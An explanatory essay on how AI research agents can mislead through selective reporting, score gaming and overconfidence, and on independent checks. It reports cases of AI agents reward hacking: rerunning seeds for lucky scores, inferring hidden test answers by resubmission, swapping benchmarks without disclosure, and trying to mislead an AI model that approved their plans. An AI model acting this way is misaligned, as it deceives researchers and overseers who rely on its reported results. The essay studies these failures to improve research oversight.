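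AI agents that can easily run many analyses also weaken robustness checks, in which authors show that a result survives other reasonable ways of analysing the data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reasonable analyses support a claim. A random selection of 50 would include about 5 that support it, but an agent that has run all 1,000 can present 50 that all do. A reviewer can prevent this by asking what share of all 1,000 analyses support the claim, which an honest author can now easily report.

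Machine learning papers usually report a score on a test set instead of a significance test, but the problem is the same. Suppose a method's true accuracy is 80% and the test has 1,000 questions. Its score will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If a system tries 40 variants with the same true accuracy and unrelated errors, the best score will be about 82.7% on average. A paper could present the extra 2.7 points as an improvement over the baseline, but the gain would disappear on a new set of questions.

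### An audit of two AI research systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for selective reporting and three other faults. The researchers invented a task, because language models may have seen any well-known one during training. Each example in the task is a row of symbols with different shapes and colours, and a hidden rule sorts the rows into "accept" and "reject". One rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to design a method for learning the rule, test it and write a paper.

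To see whether the systems favour easy benchmarks, Luo and colleagues prepared 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and asked each system to choose four. They also showed the systems an invented best previous score for each dataset, with higher scores for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and, in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, took the first four datasets on the list, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist chose from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time, compared with 18% when it couldn't see the previous scores. It may not have been trying to look good, since a high previous score also leaves less room for improvement. But readers would judge the method by four datasets without knowing that the system had picked them for their position on a list or their high scores.

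To detect data leakage, in which test data influence training, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test labels. They ran each system 20 times and found no sign of this. (In a talk about the project, Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, said that the systems do look at test data, but the paper reports that neither did.)

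Luo and colleagues had flipped labels in the benchmark, which limited the accuracy a system could reach. The AI Scientist still reported accuracies of 97% to 100% in four runs, far above that limit. It had swapped the benchmark for a smaller sample or for data it had generated itself, and its papers sometimes did not mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it. The reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping. Luo and colleagues knew that a perfect score was impossible because they had set the limit, but a referee would normally have no such limit to compare the score with.

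The third fault, metric misuse, means choosing a measure of success because it makes the results look better. The researchers defined two equally reasonable measures. One was shape-weighted accuracy,

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i s_i c_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the number of different shapes in row *i*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the method classified the row correctly and 0 if it did not. The other measure did the same with colours. The researchers then mislabelled 30% of the test rows that contained all four shapes, which lowered the shape-weighted score more than the colour-weighted one. In other runs, they did the reverse. A system trying to look good would report only the higher score.

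The researchers found no evidence that the systems chose measures to flatter their results, but the choices were still arbitrary. When the instructions listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which it gave the less favorable result. When the instructions listed it second, the system reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead.

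The most serious fault was in how both systems decide which experiment to report. Machine learning researchers normally compare versions of a method on a validation set and use the test set only once, at the end. In both systems, a language model judge chooses between experiments and has access to their test scores. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, all ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment on the other data had the worst test score. A judge that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

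| Experiment chosen by the internal judge | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best on training and validation, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst on training and validation, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

The mistake was to let the judges see the test scores. The system uses the score to pick the winner, and the paper then presents the same score as if it came from a fresh test. With 40 equally good candidates, this could produce the 2.7-point improvement calculated above. The judges' choice is defensible, since a test score is usually a better guide to future performance than a training score, and a person who saw both might choose the same way.

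### What an auditor can detect

Luo and colleagues next tested whether an AI auditor could find these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash what to look for and had it assess each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
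|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing results afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the auditor learned almost nothing from the papers. Most of the relevant information was not in them, and even a more careful or more capable reader could not have recovered it. Data leakage shows up in the code that divides the data. To detect that a system chose which experiment to report after seeing the results, an auditor has to compare the reported experiment with all the others in the logs.

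The workflow record helped the auditor a lot but did not make it reliable. With it, the auditor flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones. If 20 of every 100 submissions had a fault, the auditor would flag about 16 faulty submissions and 24 sound ones. A journal could use such an auditor to decide which papers need a closer look, but should not reject papers based on its flags alone.

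The auditor might do worse in practice. The two systems rarely or never committed some of the faults, so the researchers planted examples by hand, for instance by editing the code to mix test data into the training data and changing the logs to match. Faults that arise naturally may be harder to spot. An auditor also needs a complete record, and it couldn't see discarded runs that a system didn't log. But the auditor here was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model from 2025, and a current model or a human expert might find more.

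Some papers also contain statements that their own records contradict. *Scientist One*, which describes a research system from Google, reports an audit of 60 papers written by four AI systems. Every baseline system had at least one failure of evidence, and some papers gave scores on the wrong scale. Evaluations of how well a paper reads also miss such errors. To address them, the team requires every claim in a paper to be traceable to the evidence behind it.

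### Repeating an experiment until it works

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) criticize Luo's audit for covering systems that could handle only fairly simple programs. They note that an earlier analysis of failures by Beel and colleagues also dealt with an early version of The AI Scientist. Their own system uses a modern coding agent and works like a new research student. A person gives it a published paper and its code. The system identifies a limitation of the paper's method, then proposes and programs an improvement. It modifies the program until the results beat the original method, making up to 50 attempts. Finally, it tests which parts of the new method matter and writes a paper.

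Stopping at the first success is a form of selective reporting. If each of 50 attempts had an independent 5% chance of beating the original by luck, the system would succeed 92% of the time without improving anything. In practice, attempts build on one another and some will be real improvements, so this figure only illustrates why success under this stopping rule is weak evidence. People also often improve methods by trial and error, which does no harm if they then test the final version on data not used in the search. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot work out why a modification helps, and that it may have found some of its solutions by chance, so these might not work on other datasets.

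The team generated six papers from each of three published ones, and an author who knew the original work chose the best of each six after examining the text, results and code. An AI reviewer gave the three chosen papers an average of 5.75 out of 10, compared with 2.75 to 4.5 for papers from five other AI systems. But the chosen papers were not always the highest-scoring ones. For one of the original papers, the chosen version scored 6, while others scored 6.25 and 6.5. The team found more invented numbers and claims in these higher-scoring versions than in the chosen one, so a lab that selected papers by review score alone would have published a worse one.

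The team also submitted papers from an earlier version of the system to Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems are the main authors and the reviewers. The AI reviewers found the papers technically sound and clear, but criticised the small improvements, the lack of comparisons with other methods and the weak theoretical justification. The conference rejected the papers. The team agreed with the criticisms but noted that people had helped with most of the accepted papers.

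Miyai and colleagues encountered several risks while developing their system, including inflated review scores, wrong citations, misread results and descriptions of work that never happened. The system revises each draft in response to comments from AI reviewers, so it has some opportunity to learn what raises its review scores. It originally copied numerical results into its tables and sometimes got them wrong. These mistakes became much rarer when the team had a program convert the result files into tables.

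### When a score stands in for the finding

In some research, a system's main output is a score, and people have to decide what it shows. Anthropic has tested AI agents on this kind of research in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

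The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy after training on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}$$

For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% without those labels has a PGR of 0.75.

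Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was unequal because the agents worked for 800 hours in total, could invent new methods, and could submit their predictions for scoring without limit.

Some agents raised their scores without improving their method. They trained many models that differed only in their random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and built the next models from it. They also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and resubmitting. If the score rose, the new prediction was right, and if it fell, the old one was. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

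On two other tasks, the agents found ways to do without the teacher. They noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was often the right one. When they had to judge whether programs were correct, they ran them. High scores obtained in these ways are not evidence of progress on learning from a weak teacher. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

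"The agents recovered 97% of the gap" is therefore true but could easily mislead. Wen and colleagues say unlimited scoring in effect turned the test set into a validation set, so some of the 0.97 may be due to selection. Performance on other tasks is better evidence. The best method also worked on the maths and programming tasks, while a second worked on maths but failed on programming. The researchers also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not adapt the method well enough, and think a better version might still work.

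### A follow-up with stricter checks

A second Anthropic study, from August 2026, made the score harder to game. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs. They measured each behaviour with three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new method closed:

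$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{untrained score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{untrained score}}$$

The overall score was a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* results together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore could not score well by improving results on only some of the benchmarks.

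The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. A separate AI model checked their code for forbidden shortcuts. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it. The agent could not change the paper after seeing the result, which stopped it from inventing a justification later. A leaderboard ranked all the methods by score, so anyone reading about the winning method could also see how many others the agents had tried.

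For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for the same benchmarks. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of work on average. Chen and colleagues caution that only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is probably somewhat too high.

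The team used AI monitors to look for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the AI model that approved its plans. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result. The monitors may have missed some cases, but Chen and colleagues say that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Cheating might be much harder to catch in agents that were.

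These methods carried over to new tests better than those in the first study. For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations, found less bad behaviour in almost every case. The Petri results are especially useful because the team did not use them to choose between methods, but did use the hidden benchmark to choose which method to audit. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise.

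Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This result is more impressive than the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4, but harder to interpret than the tests on small models. Petri supplied the score that Claude Sonnet 5 was optimising, so it was no longer an independent check. The audit also covered only the ten behaviours, so a model could do well on it and still behave badly in ways it did not measure.

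## Overconfidence and the illusion of understanding

A method that comes out best of 40 attempts by luck can mislead both the AI system that found it and the paper's readers. The system is overconfident if it reports the result as more certain than its record justifies. A scientist can also trust the system too much and accept a finding without a check that would have taken an afternoon. Even when a finding is true, a scientist can wrongly believe they understand it.

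Overconfidence in a system, excessive trust in it, and an illusion of understanding can each occur without the others, though people often confuse them. Suppose a system gives a new catalyst a 60% chance of working, and is right about 60% of the time when it gives that figure. The system is not overconfident, but a chemist who immediately builds a factory process around the catalyst trusts it too much. A colleague who tests the catalyst, finds that it works and reads the system's explanation may feel that she understands it, yet have no idea what slightly larger pores would do. Better calibration would not help either chemist much.

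### Systems that are too sure of their findings

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. A system is perfectly calibrated if, among all the findings to which it gives a probability *c*, a share *c* are true:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c$$

Suppose a system reports 100 findings, and later work settles all of them.

| Stated confidence | Findings | True findings | Share true |
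|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% |

The system is overconfident by 20 percentage points in the top row and 5 in the bottom row. The average gap, weighted by each row's share of the findings, is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error. A laboratory that builds on every finding in the top row would expect 6 of the 60 to be false, but 18 would be.

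A well-calibrated system can still be uninformative. One that gave each of the 100 findings a 64% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but the laboratory could not use its answers to choose which findings to pursue. The Brier score measures both calibration and informativeness. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a true finding and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. The system in the table scores 0.250, the same as answering 50% every time. Answering 64% every time scores 0.230. Correcting the system's 90% to 70% and its 60% to 55% would bring its score to 0.225, the best of the three, because its ranking of the findings was useful even though its probabilities were wrong.

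This correction requires knowing how earlier findings turned out. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, but a finding in biology may take years to settle, and most papers give no probability that their claims are true. A looser measure is whether a paper's claims are as strong as its evidence allows.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study that used such a measure. More than 40 researchers followed 936 AI agents for 12 weeks. People chose broad research themes. Each agent typically took one study from literature review to publication, while exchanging criticism and code with the others. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher on "claim calibration", rigour and clarity, but lower on novelty and significance. The agents also routinely corrected their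 own preliminary claims in public.

This is encouraging, but someone who rates only the text cannot detect that a modest, well-worded claim rests on a bug. When the evaluation used only the text, the agents often overlooked errors in their code and overstated null findings, treating a failure to detect an effect as evidence that there is none. Fa and Culjak's second agent would have made this mistake if it had declared the link between vitamin D and depression disproved, since its interval included the first agent's estimate. In the final week, one laboratory set up a journal for the agents' work, and running the code and data revealed flaws that text-only AI review had missed.

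The research group Epoch AI found an example of misplaced confidence when it tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models against the requirements employees have to meet. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. At that rate, a model that answered correctly in 90% of its completed runs would appear to score only 70%. Rerunning a few of the failed cases with a higher token limit would have exposed the mistake.

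In November, Epoch AI published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested, which included the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

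None of this measures calibration in the strict sense. A model may stop at its first attempt because its training rewarded finishing quickly, and it may rate its own output higher because the style is familiar. But the effect on research is similar to that of poor calibration. Many AI research systems choose between experiments and drafts themselves. One that favours its own work will tend to stop too early and discard better ideas from people, and asking it whether its finding is sound is a poor check.

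### Scientists who are too sure of the system

A scientist relies too much on an AI system if its wrong advice leads to mistakes that he or she would not have made alone. An experiment can measure this by giving some experts wrong advice and others none:

$$\text{over-reliance} = P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{wrong advice}) - P(\text{same wrong answer} \mid \text{no advice})$$

The group without advice matters because experts make some of the same mistakes unaided. If 50% of experts give the wrong answer after wrong advice and 20% give it without advice, the advice accounts for 30 percentage points. Wen's experiment with student programmers was similar but had no group working alone, so it cannot separate over-reliance from ordinary mistakes.

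Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, review experiments on when people trust AI. People trust it more for tasks that seem objective, that call for deliberation instead of intuition, and where human bias would be unwelcome. Trust also rises with workload and task difficulty. Research has all of these features. People also trust AI more outside their own field, where they are least able to notice that a result is too good to be true.

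Expertise probably offers some protection, though Messeri and Crockett say its effect needs more study. In *Fraud and the false optimism of AI for science*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica points out that AI makes it tempting to use methods one does not know well. One reader replied with a story about a senior mathematician at a workshop on AI for mathematics. He found the tools very useful, but said his students brought him results that they believed and he quickly saw were wrong. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that someone who can use a tool may not be able to judge what it produces.

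An expert reviewer can even make the final answers less accurate. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and an expert overrules 5% of its right answers and corrects 60% of its wrong ones. The final answers are right 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 91.5% of the time, a small gain. If the expert's skills fade and she corrects only 20% of the wrong answers, the figure drops to 87.5%. She would then do better to accept every answer, although nobody would catch the system's errors.

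There are reasons to expect skills to fade. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle only the rare, serious failures, while taking away the practice they need to handle them. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) recounts her argument. Da Silva, Du and Eyal fear that young scientists in automated laboratories will never learn how an instrument behaves when something is off, or when to question an automated result. Their concern is an informed opinion rather than an experimental finding.

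Their main example of misplaced trust is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2023, its team reported making 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks, with a success rate of 71%. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Many of the claimed discoveries came from reinterpretations or errors of analysis. *Nature* eventually published a correction. The case shows that an automated laboratory's mistakes can get past its own scientists and a leading journal. But a human team could have made similar mistakes, so it is hard to say how far trust in the automation contributed.

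In surveys, scientists express doubts about AI. In a survey by the publisher Wiley that da Silva and colleagues cite, the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, and the share worried about hallucinations (plausible but false statements) rose from 51% to 64%. In another survey, of 3,000 researchers, 58% used AI in their research but only 27% felt adequately trained. These surveys are weak evidence of how often scientists are misled, because people who worry about AI's mistakes in general may still accept a particular wrong answer.

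### Four roles and three illusions

Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a cognitive scientist, worry mainly about a problem that would remain even if AI systems made no mistakes. They fear a science in which "we produce more but understand less". In recent papers about AI in science, they identified four roles that scientists hope AI will fill.

| Role | Stage of research | What scientists hope AI will do |
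|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Study design | Search and summarise the literature, and suggest hypotheses |
| Surrogate | Data collection | Generate data that are hard or expensive to collect, including the answers of simulated people |
| Quant | Data analysis | Find patterns in data too large or complex for people |
| Arbiter | Peer review | Judge the merit of papers and predict whether findings will replicate |

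Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* gives an example of a Surrogate. Computer scientists used ChatGPT to simulate the Milgram experiment, in which an authority figure told people to give what they believed were painful electric shocks to someone else. Three quarters of the simulated participants gave shocks of 300 volts or more, and according to the magazine, the model responded much as people had. But the experiment is famous, and the model's training data very probably included accounts of it, so the model may only have reproduced the known result. Crockett's example of an Arbiter is a program that was supposed to predict from a paper's wording whether its findings would replicate. Crockett and Messeri thought this technically implausible.

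Using AI in one role also creates demand for it in others. Surrogates produce large datasets for Quants to analyse, which leads to more papers for Arbiters to judge and Oracles to summarise. Crockett adds that many fields may use the same underlying model, so one error in it could spread widely.

Of the three illusions that Messeri and Crockett say can follow from relying on AI, the illusion of explanatory depth has the best experimental support. It is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. In one online experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although they had no basis for this. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, and so did students who answered test questions with an AI assistant. A related mistake is to treat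 a model that predicts well as an explanation, because something can predict an event without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm.

The illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that one is exploring every testable hypothesis, when one is exploring only those that AI tools can test. Messeri and Crockett argue partly by analogy with social science, where questionnaires that are easy to run online became more common than measurements of behaviour when online studies became popular. The study of 936 agents provides more direct evidence of narrowing. In that study, 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Agents without human direction clustered around small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks, although overall the agents covered about as many topics as people did. These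 findings show a narrower search, but they don't show that anyone mistook it for a broad one, as the illusion requires.

The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint, when it actually reflects its training data and its developers. Developers can make dozens or hundreds of judgements about what data to include and how to train on them, and users rarely see these judgements. Messeri and Crockett cite papers that recommend AI reviewers because they would be free of human bias. Their other evidence is about what science would lose if such tools replaced people. Teams whose members think differently are better at solving complex problems, and teams with more ethnic and gender diversity produce papers that are cited more. However, citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and the argument is weaker if AI joins a diverse team instead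 of replacing some of its members.

Messeri and Crockett argue that more sophisticated models cannot remove these illusions, because they arise from how people treat the tools. That is less clearly true of the illusion of explanatory depth. A more fluent explanation could strengthen that illusion, but a system that set its readers exercises, like Krenn and Champion's Teacher AI, would soon show them what they had not understood.

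### The comparison with instruments

One objection is that scientists have always used instruments they do not fully understand. A biologist can use a microscope without knowing much optics, and the theorists on Hardwig's 99-author paper could not have built the equipment. Jessica compares AI with calculators and with the statistical computing that made once-intractable models common. One reader of the post notes that textbooks and software already automate parts of science so that people can work at a higher level. Another describes using AI to learn how survey weights affect the precision of estimates, instead of relearning the matrix algebra behind the formulas. This reader no longer understands the algebra in detail but has gained an arguably more useful understanding of what the weights do.

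Messeri and Crockett reply that scientists treat AI as a collaborator, sometimes a superhuman one, and therefore trust it in ways they would not trust a tool. This is true of some scientists, but they could change that attitude and still use AI.

An instrument does one job, and its users can test it on known cases. A thermometer that reads 2°C in melting ice today, when it should read 0°C, will probably be about two degrees too high tomorrow, and its user can allow for that. An AI research system decides which data to exclude, which comparison to run and when to stop. One good decision is weak evidence about the next, because the next may involve a different problem. Jessica similarly distinguishes people who use AI as a "means of computation", knowing enough to check everything it did and actually checking it, from people who leave the decisions to it and so compromise the work by their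 own expert standards.

So the comparison holds for a program with a narrow task and a long record of tests against experiment, such as one that predicts protein structures, but not for a system that makes the decisions and also writes the only account of them.

### Detectors that work for reasons nobody knows

Krenn's gravitational-wave detectors are an unusually clear case because the AI had a narrow task and people can check the result. Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space, and detectors register them by comparing laser beams that have travelled along different paths. Hundreds of researchers have worked on detector designs over 20 to 30 years. Krenn and Champion report that AI algorithms used by Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari found more than a dozen new designs that are more sensitive, at least in theory. The researchers can calculate how each design performs, by hand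 or with software, but after half a year of analysis they still could not see why the designs worked.

The claim rests on a calculation that does not depend on the algorithm that found the designs, and the researchers openly admit that they do not understand the designs, so nobody is overconfident here. The case therefore shows the drawbacks of not understanding a result when nothing else has gone wrong.

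De Regt and the philosopher Dennis Dieks proposed that scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Someone who understands gases, for example, can say that heating a sealed bottle will raise the pressure inside without working out by how much. This criterion is useful for detecting the illusion of explanatory depth because it depends on what people can do, not on a feeling of insight. One can ask a scientist what would happen if a single thing changed, then check the answer by calculation or experiment.

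If someone removed a mirror from a detector or lengthened one of the beams' paths, Krenn's team would presumably have to calculate the effect on its sensitivity each time. They know the physics of light and mirrors very well, so the gap is in their understanding of how these particular arrangements use it.

This is only a small disadvantage when they decide whether to believe the claim. If the calculation includes everything relevant, a reviewer who relies on it to accept a design has better evidence than one who accepts a design because the explanation seemed clear.

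Not understanding a design matters more to anyone who wants to go beyond it. Krenn's group usually needs weeks to understand a solution its programs find, as it did with a new way of entangling photons in 2017. Once the researchers understand the idea, they can apply it elsewhere, as they did with the solution that Theseus simplified. Without that understanding, they may need another search for each new requirement, such as a different range of frequencies or cheaper mirrors.

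Understanding a design can also help people notice what a check has left out. A calculation covers only the noise sources someone thought to include. Suppose a design worked only if one mirror stayed steadier than any real mount can hold it. A physicist who saw that the design depended on that mirror would ask about the mount. Someone who had only the final sensitivity figure might not learn of the problem until after building the detector, and would then have few clues about how to fix it.

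Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment in particle physics. It would be enormously useful, but they say scientists would still want to know how it reached its answers. They also ask what would motivate researchers who had gone from explorers to passive students. Jessica says this matters for a practical reason: science depends on people who find the work meaningful enough to do it well and to push back on sloppy results. If those people leave, fewer competent reviewers will remain to check the findings that no calculation can settle.

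There may be no explanation of the detectors that people can follow. Krenn and Champion point out that humans look for simplified models because their memory and speed are limited, and that an advanced system might develop models beyond human capabilities. But half a year is not long, and de Regt and Dieks's criterion depends on context, so a design that is opaque today could become intelligible once someone finds a better way to represent it, as happened with Theseus. In the meantime, researchers can change one part of a design at a time in the calculation and see which changes ruin its sensitivity. This would tell a builder which parts need the most care, though it would not explain the design.

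## Independent checks on experimental and computational findings

Nobody understands Krenn's detector designs, but they are believable because physicists can calculate their sensitivity without using the algorithm that found them. Most experimental and computational findings cannot be verified by such a calculation, so reviewers must rely on weaker checks. The value of these checks depends mainly on how independent they are of the system that produced the finding.

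### Three conditions for independence

A check is independent if the checker chooses what to test, has the raw evidence, and does not share the errors of the person or AI system that produced the finding. Few checks fully meet all three conditions, so independence is a matter of degree.

Who chooses the test matters because an author can steer a checker towards the sound parts of a study. Suppose someone invented 5 of the 100 measurements behind a paper. If the author picks 10 for the checker to compare with the instrument's own files, the checker may well find nothing wrong. If the checker picks 10 at random, the chance of including at least one invented measurement is about 42%, and with 30 it is about 84%.

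Without the raw evidence, a checker can notice that something is wrong but can't tell what. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people guided an AI coding agent but saw only its programs' output. The agent never completed a full task. Many different bugs can produce the same wrong output, so their feedback did not tell the agent where to look. The agent made progress again once the feedback drew on the code itself. A referee who has only the paper is in a similar position, as was the AI auditor that did little better than chance until it saw the logs and code.

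The third condition is easiest to see in numbers. Take two checkers who each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their misses are identical, the figure is 20%, and the second checker has added nothing. In general, if each checker misses a share *m* of errors and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical),

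$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

With *m* at 20% and a correlation of 0.5, both checkers miss 12% of errors.

It can therefore be better to add a less accurate checker who makes different mistakes than a more accurate one who makes the same mistakes. If the first checker misses 20% of errors and the second misses 40% for unrelated reasons, only 8% get past both. A laboratory can estimate the correlation between two checkers' misses by planting known errors. If each checker misses 200 out of 1,000 and 120 of these are the same, the correlation is 0.5. Adding checkers also increases false alarms. If two checkers each wrongly object to 10% of sound findings, for unrelated reasons, at least one of them will object to 19%.

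### The ladder of checks

Ding and colleagues rank types of checks by how strongly passing one implies that the claim is true and by how hard it is for a system to pass without deserving to.

| Rung | Kind of check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal verifier | A proof checker tests every step of a theorem |
| 2 | Executable test | A program runs on cases with known answers |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulator | An instrument measures how well a new film conducts |
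| 4 | Comparison with sources | A reader looks up the paper that a claim cites |
| 5 | Learned score or other proxy | A reward model grades an answer |
| 6 | Human expert judgement | A referee reads a manuscript |
| 7 | Agreement among AI agents, or their logs | Several agents discuss a result and vote |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | A system rates its own paper |

Formal proof checking is by far the strongest check, because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Running a program is the second strongest. The program can give the right answer for the wrong reason, but good writing does not help it pass. Ding and colleagues find that most research agents built on language models depend on weaker checks.

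The order is less convincing in the middle. Anthropic's agents worked out hidden answers by resubmitting their predictions to an automatic scorer, so an executable test that a system can query without limit may deserve a lower place than a careful measurement. Ranking learned scores above human experts is also odd, since CycleResearcher's AI reviewer gave the papers it rated highest much higher scores than human reviewers did. Ding and colleagues themselves warn that a learned verifier is a model that another model can game.

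Parts of a single finding can also have different levels of support. Suppose an automated laboratory reports that a film conducts electricity well because its crystals line up in a certain way. The instrument tests the conductivity, but the explanation may be only a language model's guess, and the measurement would have been the same if the guess were wrong. Ding and colleagues see this as a recurring failure in the field, in which the best-tested part of a result lends credibility to an untested interpretation. The measurement also covers only the range of materials that the laboratory tried.

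Nine of the 24 working systems in the survey use each result to decide what to do next. The survey found that an outside check drove this process in only one, a 2020 materials platform called CAMEO, where a physical measurement determined the next experiment. Seven relied on something internal, such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer, and the developers of the ninth gave no evidence of how its feedback worked. ChatBattery did not meet this strict standard because chemists synthesised only its final candidate, although a test at the end may be enough for someone deciding whether to trust that candidate.

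Systems are often published without the materials a reviewer would need. The survey found that 83% of systems had published code, 71% had published prompts, and 38% had published seeds or execution traces. Developers disclosed how they had selected their results for two thirds of the systems, and reported any method of checking that an idea was new for 38%. One person extracted these figures from the papers. A second person, who worked from the abstracts of ten systems, agreed 90% of the time about what the developers had released, but only 60% of the time about selection and novelty, so the figures for code and seeds are the most reliable. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs.

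### Rerunning the code

In a hypothetical example for comparing methods of checking, an AI research system studies the records of 1,000 patients at one hospital and reports that a blood marker predicts with 80% accuracy who will respond to a drug.

The easiest check is to rerun the system's code on the same data, with the same software versions and random seeds, and compare the output with the paper. This catches invented or miscopied numbers, steps missing from the description, and results from a dataset other than the one the paper describes. It misses any mistake in the code itself. Suppose the code used blood samples taken after treatment had begun, when the drug had already changed the marker in the patients it helped. The marker would be useless for deciding whom to treat, but rerunning the code would give the same 80% result every time.

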